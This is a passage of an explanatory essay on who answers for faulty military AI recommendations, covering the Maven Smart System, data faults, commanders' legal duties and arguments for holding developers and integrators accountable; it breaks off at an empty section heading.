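# Accountability for military AI recommendations: vendors, operators and commanders

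## What military decision-support AI does and who stands behind a recommendation

Armed forces collect far more data than their staffs can read, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort it. The software is usually a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an assessment or an action but leaves the decision to a person. The recommendation may be a label on an image, a ranking of threats, a warning, a forecast or a proposed course of action.

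Several organisations contribute to a military AI recommendation. One company trains the model, another may build it into a military system, and an agency keeps the records it draws on. A service member reads the recommendation and an officer gives the order. When a recommendation is wrong, lawyers, ethicists, officers and engineers disagree about which of the people and organisations involved should answer for the result. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could have foreseen the fault, whether the user could have caught it, whether investigators can trace it, and whether anyone can make those who caused it bear the consequences.

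### Decision support and autonomous weapons

For decades, armed forces have used computers to support decisions. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes the traditional systems as rule-based: a planner enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and a fixed formula returns its range. AI systems instead extract statistical patterns from large data sets, and people often struggle to follow the steps from input to output. An engineer can check the range formula, but an error in a learned model may come from training examples that none of its users have seen.

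The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI decision-support systems as combining sources such as satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals, and presenting analyses, recommendations and predictions to decision makers. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska made the same distinction at a panel recorded in Woodcock (2023), *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, saying that a decision-support system needs a human to turn its output into action. The same image-recognition model could therefore serve in either kind of system, because they differ in how the model is connected to the weapon.

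Military leaders cite that human step when they defend these tools. US Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," in a statement that opens Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), *Beyond Targeting*. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* considers this false comfort, because the software shapes the choice before a person makes it. An analyst who sees ten ranked alerts out of ten thousand decides only among the ten. Both points can be true, because a person can give the order even when the software has left little to decide. How much is left also depends on the task. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer on the panel that Woodcock recorded, noted that when a system only detects objects, its output still passes through people who can catch errors, whereas a system that selects actions leaves people much less chance to catch them.

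### Three fields of use

Cyber operations are actions in or through computer networks to defend, spy on or disrupt systems and data. A defensive tool typically rates an alert from one server as a likely intrusion and recommends disconnecting that server from the network. Electronic warfare includes finding, jamming and protecting radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals. A typical tool labels an incoming radar pulse as coming from a particular type of transmitter and warns the crew. Information operations try to influence what people believe and decide, or to counter such efforts by others. A tool might flag a cluster of accounts as a coordinated campaign and suggest that analysts look at it first.

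Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that governments and companies have proposed into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Mapping public sentiment counts as situational awareness, while forecasting political instability counts as prediction and deserves more suspicion. Forecasters can reliably predict the weather only a week or so ahead, even with excellent instruments and well-understood physical laws, and human decisions are harder to observe and model than the weather.

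The check requires ground truth, an independently established fact to compare with the recommendation. Technicians can examine the server for malware, but for some advice no such fact will ever exist. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) makes this point about AI advice on whether to start a war, because nobody can know afterwards what would have happened under the other choice.

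### From raw data to a commander's order

Several roles recur throughout the debate. The developer builds or trains a model. The integrator combines models, data feeds and user software into a working military system. A vendor is any company that sells a model or system to the armed forces, so it may be a developer, an integrator or both. The data owner maintains the records that a system is trained on or uses in operation. The operator is the analyst or service member who uses the tool and passes on, changes or rejects its recommendation. The commander has the authority to order or approve the action.

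The table follows an alert through an imagined network-defence tool. Contracts vary, so the right-hand column gives the usual arrangement.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors and logs record past network activity | Data owner |
| Labelling | Analysts mark each example as intrusion or normal activity | Developer, or the armed force if the data is secret |
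| Training | Engineers adjust the model until its answers fit the labels | Developer |
| Integration | Engineers connect the model to data feeds, access rights and the analyst's screen | Integrator |
| Testing | Testers compare the system's answers with known cases | Developer and integrator, then the armed force before acceptance |
| Deployment | Officials approve a version for particular units and tasks | Armed force |
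| Live data | Current traffic, equipment lists and threat reports reach the system | Data owner |
| Output | The screen shows "likely intrusion", a score and a proposed step | Developer for the model, integrator for the display and alert threshold |
| Operator review | An analyst compares the alert with other evidence | Operator |
| Commander's decision | An officer orders or refuses the disconnection | Commander |

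Control passes between several parties down the chain, and a system can fail at a handover even when every component works. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with a case that did not involve AI. In 2025, senior US officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal, and a journalist received all the messages because an official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked and nobody hacked anything, but the officials were using a consumer app that no integrator had adapted for that purpose.

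According to the same study, integrators draw little attention as long as they do their job well, and public discussion concentrates on developers and users. That is a serious omission for anyone assigning blame, because integrators are supposed to make sure that developers know how the armed force will use the system and that users understand what the display means. In the table's example, a badly chosen alert threshold would be the integrator's mistake, though to the analyst it would look like a bad model.

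Operator review is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other available information casts doubt on it. The ICRC considers this bias especially strong under pressure and stress, which is when armed forces most want the software's speed.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented working example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative launched in 2017 that still includes more than this platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains enough detail to reconstruct the platform's layers fairly fully.

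The system starts with government data feeds. The version in use at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since, so a single screen depends on many data owners. Computer-vision models then search the images. Under a division of labour set up in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a government body, was responsible for producing these models, which makes the government a developer too. Palantir, a data-analytics company, is the main software integrator. Its platform combines the feeds, displays detected objects in a yellow box and ranks possible responses. Another Palantir layer connects the system to large language models from outside companies, which answer questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to draft courses of action. Military users remain responsible for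 reviewing the AI's labels.

Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief said the platform has since replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This saves a great deal of labour, but it also removes steps at which a person handled the data and might have noticed that two sources disagreed.

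Use of Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a May 2024 contract meant to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. By May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Between those dates, the US fought Operation Epic Fury against Iran, in which the Pentagon credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. An earlier assessment cited by CSIS found that an Army corps with Maven and a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The comparison measured output, and it implies that each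 of the 20 people vouched for about a hundred times as much of it as each person in the 2003 cell.

Until the spring, Maven's language model was Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and a US appeals court upheld the decision in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said that month that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that users now see newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok from xAI. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list that also includes Google's models and open-weight models such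 as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose parameters anyone can download, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

Sankar added that the switch had no operational impact, but his company sells the ability to swap models, so he has an interest in saying so. His claim also fits poorly with Michael's description of the models as having different strengths for different missions. If their strengths differ, their mistakes probably do too. Two recommendations on the same Maven screen, one from March and one from October, may have come from different developers' models, so an investigator would need a record of which model and version produced each. Sankar also said that users who build AI applications on the platform choose the model themselves. In those cases, part of the choice of supplier has moved from the vendor to the armed force.

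### Three ways data goes wrong

Poor data is wrong, incomplete or mislabelled from the start. If an intruder was already inside a network when its owner recorded a month of "normal" traffic for training, the model will treat the intruder's behaviour as normal.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Probasco and colleagues take an example from research on spotting flooded buildings in overhead images: a model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Even flawless training data may therefore be unsuitable. Engineers use the term concept drift when the meaning of the data changes over time. For example, a burst of logins at midnight may indicate an intrusion in peacetime but an ordinary night shift after mobilisation.

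War makes such shifts likely because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other. The ICRC warns that training data can lose its value rapidly once a conflict begins, and that the model may then need re-evaluation or retraining. An operator using the system can do neither. Yet Filler's 2026 book chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, places the blame on the user's side. Filler imagines an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile and now flags ordinary civilian life in the countryside. He attributes the failure to the person who trusted the algorithm's certification without considering the setting, not to the algorithm. How fair that is depends on whether anyone told this person where the training data came from.

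Self-generated data consists of training examples or labels that an AI model produced, whether the developer's own model or another. For example, a tool might label social media posts as foreign propaganda. If nobody checks the labels before the next version trains on them, that version learns from any false labels as if they were correct. Repeating this over several generations without enough real data can lead to model collapse, in which models stop representing rare cases and become less varied and less accurate.

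### Training data and live data

A well-trained model can also give bad advice because the records it reads in use are wrong. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns in passing that AI systems are sensitive to the quality of the data "on which they are trained or operate". In the network-defence tool, the equipment list might still describe a server as a spare machine although it now runs a base's fuel deliveries. After detecting a real anomaly, the model would look up the server in that list and propose disconnecting it at once.

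Fixing a fault in training data requires new examples and a retrained model, which is mostly the developer's work, and the fault may affect every customer who uses that model. Retraining won't fix an outdated record, which only needs a correction by the data owner. This distinction comes up again in the discussion of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Responsibility for an error is harder to trace in a layered system. Maven lets users upload their own documents for a language model to analyse, so an operator can supply the faulty record. CSIS also describes a demonstration in which Palantir's software took in detections from an external vision model and made them available to a language-model assistant. A wrong label caused by the vision model's training would reach the assistant as live data. The ICRC is concerned that an error in one system in such a chain can compound across a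 whole planning process.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and traceability

Writers on military AI often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. Responsibility is the broadest term and covers both the tasks that come with a person's role and the outcomes that their choices helped to produce. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its legal, professional or political consequences. Liability is the part of accountability that a court can enforce through punishment or compensation.

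Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how data, a model version and human steps led to a recommendation. Filler insists on distinguishing it from accountability, because a log is a forensic record and cannot be held responsible. He also argues that AI can improve traceability, because software can record which information it used and which options it rejected, which people under stress rarely do. This holds only if the log contains the right information. A record that shows the alert and the analyst's click, but not the model version or the equipment list as it stood that day, would lead investigators only to the analyst.

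Suppose the commander approves the disconnection and fuel deliveries stop. The analyst was responsible for checking the alert. The commander is accountable to superiors for the order and may lose the post. A court can hold the vendor liable only if a law or contract allows it. The doctrine of command responsibility probably does not apply, because an honest mistake about a server is not a crime. That doctrine makes commanders liable when they knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

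There may also be nobody to blame. The developer never saw the base's network, the clerk who kept the equipment list did not know that a model used it, and the analyst had thirty seconds. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed for the harm.

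## The view that commanders answer for the decision

Armed forces held officers responsible for the orders they gave long before AI existed. The US government and Chinese military writers apply the same rule to orders that follow a machine's recommendation. On this view, a model's error does not excuse an officer who acted on its recommendation without checking it, just as a scout's mistaken report would not.

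### The case for one answerable officer

On this view, the commander answers for the decision because only the commander has the authority to order the server disconnected or to refuse. Filler cites US Navy Regulations, under which a captain answers for the ship even while asleep in her cabin. If a negligent crew causes a collision while she sleeps, the navy relieves her of command. Filler adds that navies do not punish leaders for every failure, but remove those who failed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. By the same reasoning, a commander who never saw a faulty alert would still answer for whether the analysts knew the tool's limits and felt free to reject its advice.

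Supporters of this view also argue that the tool only advises. Staff officers have always given commanders some wrong advice, often from memory and under stress, and commanders have remained responsible for acting on it. Filler sees no ethical difference between trusting an algorithm without question and ordering fire on an unverified report.

Making one person answerable also stops people from passing the blame around. Otherwise, the developer can blame the integrator, the integrator the data owner, and the data owner the operator. Filler worries that confidence scores and procedural approvals will make officers feel that the system authorised the violence and that they did not choose it. Officers who know in advance that they will be blamed have a reason to ask hard questions while the answers can still prevent harm. Filler therefore attributes any accountability gap to an institution's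 choices, not to the technology.

He also recognises that senior leaders can plead ignorance and let people below them take the blame. This is a weakness because the rule works only if it holds the right rank responsible. An officer who approves one Maven recommendation among hundreds in a day probably had no say in which data feeds the platform uses or how many people staff the cell.

In line with this view, Palantir, Maven's main software integrator, says that decision rules are for its military customers to set. That is reasonable for rules about who may approve a strike, since few people would want a company to decide that. It is less convincing for the ranking of options and the alert threshold, which also shape decisions and usually come from the integrator. The position also suits Palantir commercially, because questions about a bad decision then go to the customer.

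### Official positions in the United States and China

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must use "appropriate care". The directive also repeats the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which its personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

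The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed wording that also made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems. The law professor Chris Jenks quotes this version in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. The directive leaves out "outcomes". The omission matters for hidden data faults, because an officer can use a tool with care and still get a bad outcome.

"Appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. US officials defended this flexibility in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, arguing that the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one system. They also preferred "judgment" to "control", because an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly.

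The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that the update was still pending in late July. The January 2023 text is the latest version to have attracted public notice, although the Pentagon may have quietly issued a new one.

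The memorandum praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", but its one specific sentence on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy rather than bad recommendations. A more relevant clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A government that insists on this much control has a weaker case for blaming the vendor later. Still, an official can approve a model update without knowing what was wrong with the data behind it.

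Congress may go further. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." Systems would also have to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Those reports could help commanders more than the wording on responsibility, because an officer can hardly foresee a type of fault that other units have seen but never shared. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

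Chinese military writers state the principle even more firmly. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the People's Liberation Army Daily, the official newspaper of China's top military body. Writers explicitly reserved the final decision in AI-supported operations for a human commander in 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of that growth reflects heavier coverage of AI in general, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles taking this position rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. Throughout the period, the writers gave nearly the same reason, that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war.

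One article in the newspaper, reported in DT Next's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield, Chinese military warns its forces*, recommends a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". The article leaves final decisions to commanders as a safeguard against errors inside the system that nobody can see. This model gives AI a larger role than advising, because a decision-support system would stop and wait for a person before the plan was executed.

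Because the newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, it shows what the institution is committed to in public, and Lim claims no more than that. By August 2026, purges had left only two of the seven seats on China's Central Military Commission filled, while the leadership was investing heavily in AI decision support. According to Lim, officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate their units' readiness, and those reports then become data for the AI tools. The newspaper often warns about skewed training data, in one case because it might lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. Lim found no article that connected such faults to officers' fear of reporting bad news. A Chinese commander may therefore have to answer for a faulty recommendation even though nobody can discuss the most likely cause of the fault in print.

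### The duty to take precautions

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, gives the commander-centred view much of its force. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties directly on those who plan or decide on an attack:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.
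- They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

The United States has not joined the treaty, but *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) describes precaution as a customary rule, and customary rules bind states whether or not they have signed.

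The word "feasible" determines how much checking a commander owes. Britain and some other states took it to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including those that affect the success of the operation. The treaty's official commentary considers this too broad, because a commander could then put the mission ahead of civilians. Either reading would count against an officer who had time to compare a recommendation with other evidence and chose not to.

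West lists what commanders should know before they rely on AI for targeting, including how well the system tells military from civilian objects, how often its data is updated, and how it weighs new information against old. Very little of this appears on an operator's screen. The data owner knows the update schedule, and the error rates are in test reports from the developer or the armed force. Commanders can perform this duty only if those organisations pass the information on.

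The rule can also require a commander to use AI. West says a commander may not rely on a tool that assesses targets less well than the available analysts. If the tool does better, the duty of precaution requires the state to use it where feasible. Filler makes a similar moral argument that a commander who declines to use a more accurate tool to avoid personal guilt accepts avoidable harm.

Faulty data makes this comparison difficult. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, warns that biased or outdated training data could lead a system to mistake a school for an ammunition depot. He wants systems to fall back to surveillance alone when conditions are uncertain, and lawyers to review them again as the software changes. He agrees that responsibility must stay with people, but thinks engineers and political authorities share it with commanders.

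### Command responsibility and the commander's own orders

An officer can be criminally liable in two ways: for crimes that subordinates commit, or for the officer's own orders. Command responsibility covers the subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove several things about a military commander:

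1. The commander had effective control over the forces.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime.
3. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it for investigation.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

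"Should have known" is a negligence test that covers commanders who did not know because they failed to find out what a competent officer would have found out. The customary version that West quotes uses "had reason to know", which many lawyers consider narrower because it requires information that was actually available to the commander.

The doctrine of command responsibility suits crimes committed by human subordinates. For example, soldiers who beat prisoners chose to commit a crime, and a commander who heard repeated reports of the beatings and did nothing could have disciplined them. A software error usually involves no crime by a subordinate. A model is not a person and cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who passed on its wrong label in good faith probably did not commit one either. The duty to punish also makes no sense for software, although a commander can stop using it.

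Jenks tests the doctrine with a scenario, written for the Lieber Institute, in which a human crew and an AI-enabled system each misidentify a school as an enemy command post and attack it. Their commander learns of both mistakes but sends both out again, and they continue to hit the wrong buildings. Jenks argues that the commander becomes criminally liable once it is reasonably foreseeable that using either the crew or the system would violate the law. This seems right as a moral judgement, but legally the commander's own decision to send the AI system out again is a better basis for a charge than a supposed crime by the machine.

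An officer who orders a war crime is directly liable for it, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who honestly believed that a school was a command post did not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless. Courts have disagreed on whether recklessness, meaning consciously accepting a serious risk, can be enough. A commander may therefore breach the duty of precaution without committing a war crime. National military law can cover some of these cases. In the United States, for example, dereliction of duty includes neglect, so a court-martial could convict an officer for careless checking without finding that a war crime took place.

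West is more confident that existing law is sufficient. She asks whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised it for a suitable and lawful use, and responded properly if it went wrong. If not, "and a war crime ensues", the commander is liable. The quoted condition is important to her argument because a wrong recommendation followed in good faith will often not lead to a war crime. West accepts that no individual is criminally liable for an unforeseeable software error and relies on state responsibility in such cases.

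### Operations that injure no one

Most of these duties apply to attacks during an armed conflict. In peacetime, the law of armed conflict does not govern a network-defence tool, and the commander answers under domestic law, military regulations and general international law.

During a conflict, the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians covers all military operations. The stricter duty to verify targets covers only attacks, which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by a group of international law experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about operations that only stop a system from working. The ICRC takes the broader position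 that disabling a computer can be an attack even without physical damage.

The commander who disconnects the base's own server is not attacking anyone, so the duty to verify targets does not apply to that order. If the server also supported a civilian hospital, the duty of constant care would become relevant.

Lawyers do not usually regard ordinary radio or radar jamming as an attack, because it interrupts signals without physical damage. It could count as one if it foreseeably disrupted the navigation of civilian aircraft and caused a crash. The legal duties also depend on what the crew does with a recommendation. If a tool labels a radar pulse as hostile and the crew only turns away, that is not an attack, but if the crew fires at the transmitter, the full duties of verification and proportionality apply.

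A message campaign is normally not an attack either. Some prohibitions still apply, including the ban on threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. Outside these prohibitions, a commander who wrongly treats local critics as a foreign propaganda network may harm them without breaking the law of armed conflict. Filler argues that deliberately causing civilians psychological suffering is wrong however the law classifies it, and that commanders cannot assess such harm from engagement figures or a model's confidence. Commanders are more likely to face professional or political consequences for these campaigns than criminal ones.

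US policy leaves similar gaps. Directive 3000.09 covers non-kinetic force, so it can apply to a jammer that counts as a weapon. But the Department of Defense excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover a tool that ranks network alerts or tracks narratives. The status of targeting software is more contested. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. In a June letter, the US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from targeting recommendations. The Pentagon's ethical principles apply more widely than the directive, to both combat and non-combat uses, but they set no detailed approval process.

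### Faults that a commander cannot see

The main objection to the commander-centred view is that a commander cannot foresee a fault hidden in training data. Jenks describes a system that updates its library of targets while in use and may learn the wrong thing when an enemy deceives it. He adds that other people build a tolerance for risk into the system before it reaches the commander, and the commander may not share that tolerance. It is then unclear what the commander could reasonably have foreseen, and whether it is fair to apply the "should have known" test.

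West replies that commanders may not rely on a tool they lack confidence in. On her account, they must use something else unless they have evidence that the tool behaves predictably enough for this task and place, though they need not predict the exact fault. A commander posted to a new region may not know what is wrong with a model, but can ask whether anyone has tested it there. General warnings about old data and changed conditions are now so common that no commander could plausibly claim to be unaware of the problem.

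The reply works well when the commander has reason to doubt the recommendation, but a hidden fault often gives none. Commanders will trust a tool that has passed its tests and performed well for months, and that trust may be reasonable even when the next recommendation is wrong. They may also have little practical freedom to refuse. The White House wants advanced models made available across the national security agencies "without delay", and a headquarters that has replaced older systems with Maven cannot easily return to them for one doubtful recommendation.

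Governments have accepted in principle that commanders need help to meet this standard. The United States developed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024, though it is not legally binding. The three measures most relevant to accountability are all addressed to states. States should ensure that relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use military AI. They should make data sources, design procedures and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel. They should also train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias.

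"Appropriate care" is not an established legal standard. West interprets it as a conscious decision for the particular situation, informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target and the law. On this reading, a commander can guard against hidden faults by asking for the audit, the test results and the training, and by refusing to rely on the system without them. A state that withholds them therefore weakens its own case against the commander.

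Jenks questions whether anyone should expect a culprit every time. If a careful pilot misidentifies a building, the law may treat the result as a tragic mistake, and he asks why the same mistake by an AI system should be treated differently. One practical difference is that a pilot's misjudgement usually ends with that mission, whereas a fault in training data can mislead every unit that uses the model. Someone may also have had months to find the fault before any commander saw the tool. Jenks mentions a proposal to hold testers criminally liable if they knew or should have known of such a danger and failed to limit it.

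## The view that developers and vendors should also answer

Developers and integrators make many of the choices that determine how often a military AI tool is wrong. They select training data, set alert thresholds and decide when to retrain, often before any commander has seen the tool. Supporters of vendor accountability want the people who made these choices to answer for them, without excusing the commander.

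### What users cannot see

An alert threshold can matter a great deal even if users never notice it. Suppose the network-defence tool examines 100,000 events a day, of which ten are real intrusions. At one setting it catches nine of them and raises about 100 false alarms. At a stricter setting it catches five and raises ten false alarms. A third of the alerts are then genuine, up from about one in twelve, and the analysts never see the five missed intrusions, so they may well think the tool has improved. An integrator who wants a smooth demonstration has a commercial reason to prefer the stricter setting.

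Faults in training data are just as hard for the analyst to see. If an intruder was active during the month of traffic that the model learned as normal, the analyst cannot tell this from an alert, but the developer could have checked the records before training. A developer with several customers can also notice the same false alarm at several bases, while analysts at each base see only one odd result.

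The moral case rests mainly on this difference in control and knowledge. A company that was paid to do the work and could have prevented a harm at modest cost has little excuse for failing to prevent it. Profit strengthens the argument for compensation, because the company set the price and could have put money aside for failures. It is a much weaker reason to punish an individual engineer who worked carefully.

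Holding only operators accountable can also be unfair to them. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a book chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, distinguishes "bad apples", who commit crimes, from "mad apples", who are unable to be responsible for their actions. "Cooked apples" are good people whose own armed force has put them in an impossible position for making decisions. The chapter warns that those who create, deploy and maintain decision systems may face little accountability. If investigators stop at the analyst who clicked "accept", they blame a cooked apple for choices that other people made.

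### Developers as commanders of "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to extend command responsibility to the people behind the software. Their argument has four premises:

1. A decision-support system shapes decisions inside the chain of command, so the law should treat it as a "digital subordinate".
2. A commander's duties to human subordinates have equivalents for software. Training becomes lawful design, testing and the correction of biased data, while supervision becomes monitoring with the power to halt the system. Discipline falls on the people responsible for the system.
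3. Developers, procurement officers and operators each exercise a kind of command over a different layer of the system.
4. Commanders are liable for crimes they should have known about, so these people should be liable on the same terms.

Scharf and Bazzy believe courts could do this by adapting existing law, without a new treaty. They reject strict liability, which would allow conviction without proof of intent, knowledge or negligence, because international criminal law requires moral fault for grave crimes.

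The first premise is useful as a metaphor because it discourages commanders from treating software as infallible. Legally, however, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and the premise does not establish one, since Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that AI has no agency or intent.

The second premise describes good practice well, but a developer who fails to test a model breaches a different duty from an officer who fails to restrain soldiers.

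Effective control is the main difficulty for the third premise. A note in the article explains that it means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A developer who delivered a model months earlier cannot stop an analyst from misusing it or discipline the analyst afterwards. An integrator with staff on site and the ability to suspend the software comes closer, although the White House memorandum aims to deny companies that ability. A procurement officer can refuse to buy a system or recommend cancelling the contract, but does not usually command the unit that uses it. These people influence the outcome, but existing law requires control over the forces that bring it about, which they lack.

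The fourth premise leaves out a distinction in the Rome Statute. The Statute's "should have known" test applies to military commanders and people effectively acting as such. For other superiors, a prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Most vendor staff are civilians, so the "should have known" test would probably not apply to them. The stricter test concerns knowledge of crimes, and a developer may know that a data set is poor without knowing that someone will commit a crime with the model.

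Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza for their similarity to known militants. According to the press reports they cite, its users knew it had an error rate of about 10 percent, yet analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each recommendation. The Israeli military has disputed these reports. If they are accurate, whoever approved such short reviews knew far more about the danger than a commander misled by a hidden fault would. But a military intelligence unit developed Lavender, so some of the people who built or approved it may have had command authority, which a company's engineers would normally lack. The example therefore supports holding military developers accountable more strongly than it supports doing the same for vendors.

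### Integrators as the neglected group

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, whose study of integrators supplied the Signal example, base their analysis on people's work rather than their rank. They observe that when a system fails, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error", and that both labels leave out those who fitted the system into the organisation. NATO's published summary of its AI strategy also leaves these integrators out. It refers throughout to developing and using AI but mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together.

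The study defines integrators broadly enough to include project managers, lawyers, interface designers and specialists in human error. To show what they should do, Müller and colleagues imagine a government that adopts an off-the-shelf language model to advise it on going to war. They assign the integrator ten groups of duties, in substance as follows:

- Ask whether anyone can responsibly use the model for this purpose, and consider alternatives, including keeping the existing process.
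- Investigate who made the model, what biases it has and how well its users understand it.
- Find out what they can about the training data, including whether it is relevant, permitted or deliberately corrupted.
- Establish how far further training can adapt the model, and add human checks for the faults that remain.
- Balance reliability against ease of use, so that frustrated users do not go back to the public version.
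- Document every change, explain the model's limits to users and log what goes in and comes out.
- Make the system support its advice with facts that a person can verify, and watch for feedback loops.
- Compare the model's explanations with its internal reasoning, and monitor updates to the underlying model.
- Check the model's country of origin and whose interests it may favour.
- Prepare a way to shut the system down, and require several independent human checks before anyone acts on its most serious advice.

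Most of these duties apply equally to a tool that ranks network alerts. Monitoring updates is particularly important on a platform such as Maven, where outside companies supply the language models and the suppliers have changed within a year. An integrator who tested one supplier's model has little basis for vouching for its replacement.

The study also rates how well each group handles these ten areas. Developers lack basic awareness in five of them, including the purpose of the system and what to do in an emergency. Users lack it in three, all concerned with understanding and applying the output. Integrators lack it only in emergency planning. These ratings come from the authors' consulting experience, not from measurement, and they may favor integrators because the paper is about their importance. The pattern is still plausible, because integrators are the only group whose job requires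 them to talk to both others.

Integrators often have less authority than their duties require. Senior officers and politicians can overrule them or dismiss those who work as contractors, and the difference in rank can keep integrators silent about problems. It would be unfair to blame an integrator for a threshold that a general insisted on, but unless the integrator objected in writing, an investigator might never learn of the general's role. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory induction training, minimum standards for the role, and codes of conduct with rules of accountability, but do not specify a penalty for integrators who ignore these requirements. Some integrators work for the armed force itself, so holding integrators to account will not always mean holding a vendor to account.

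### Defects, neglected maintenance and knowing assistance

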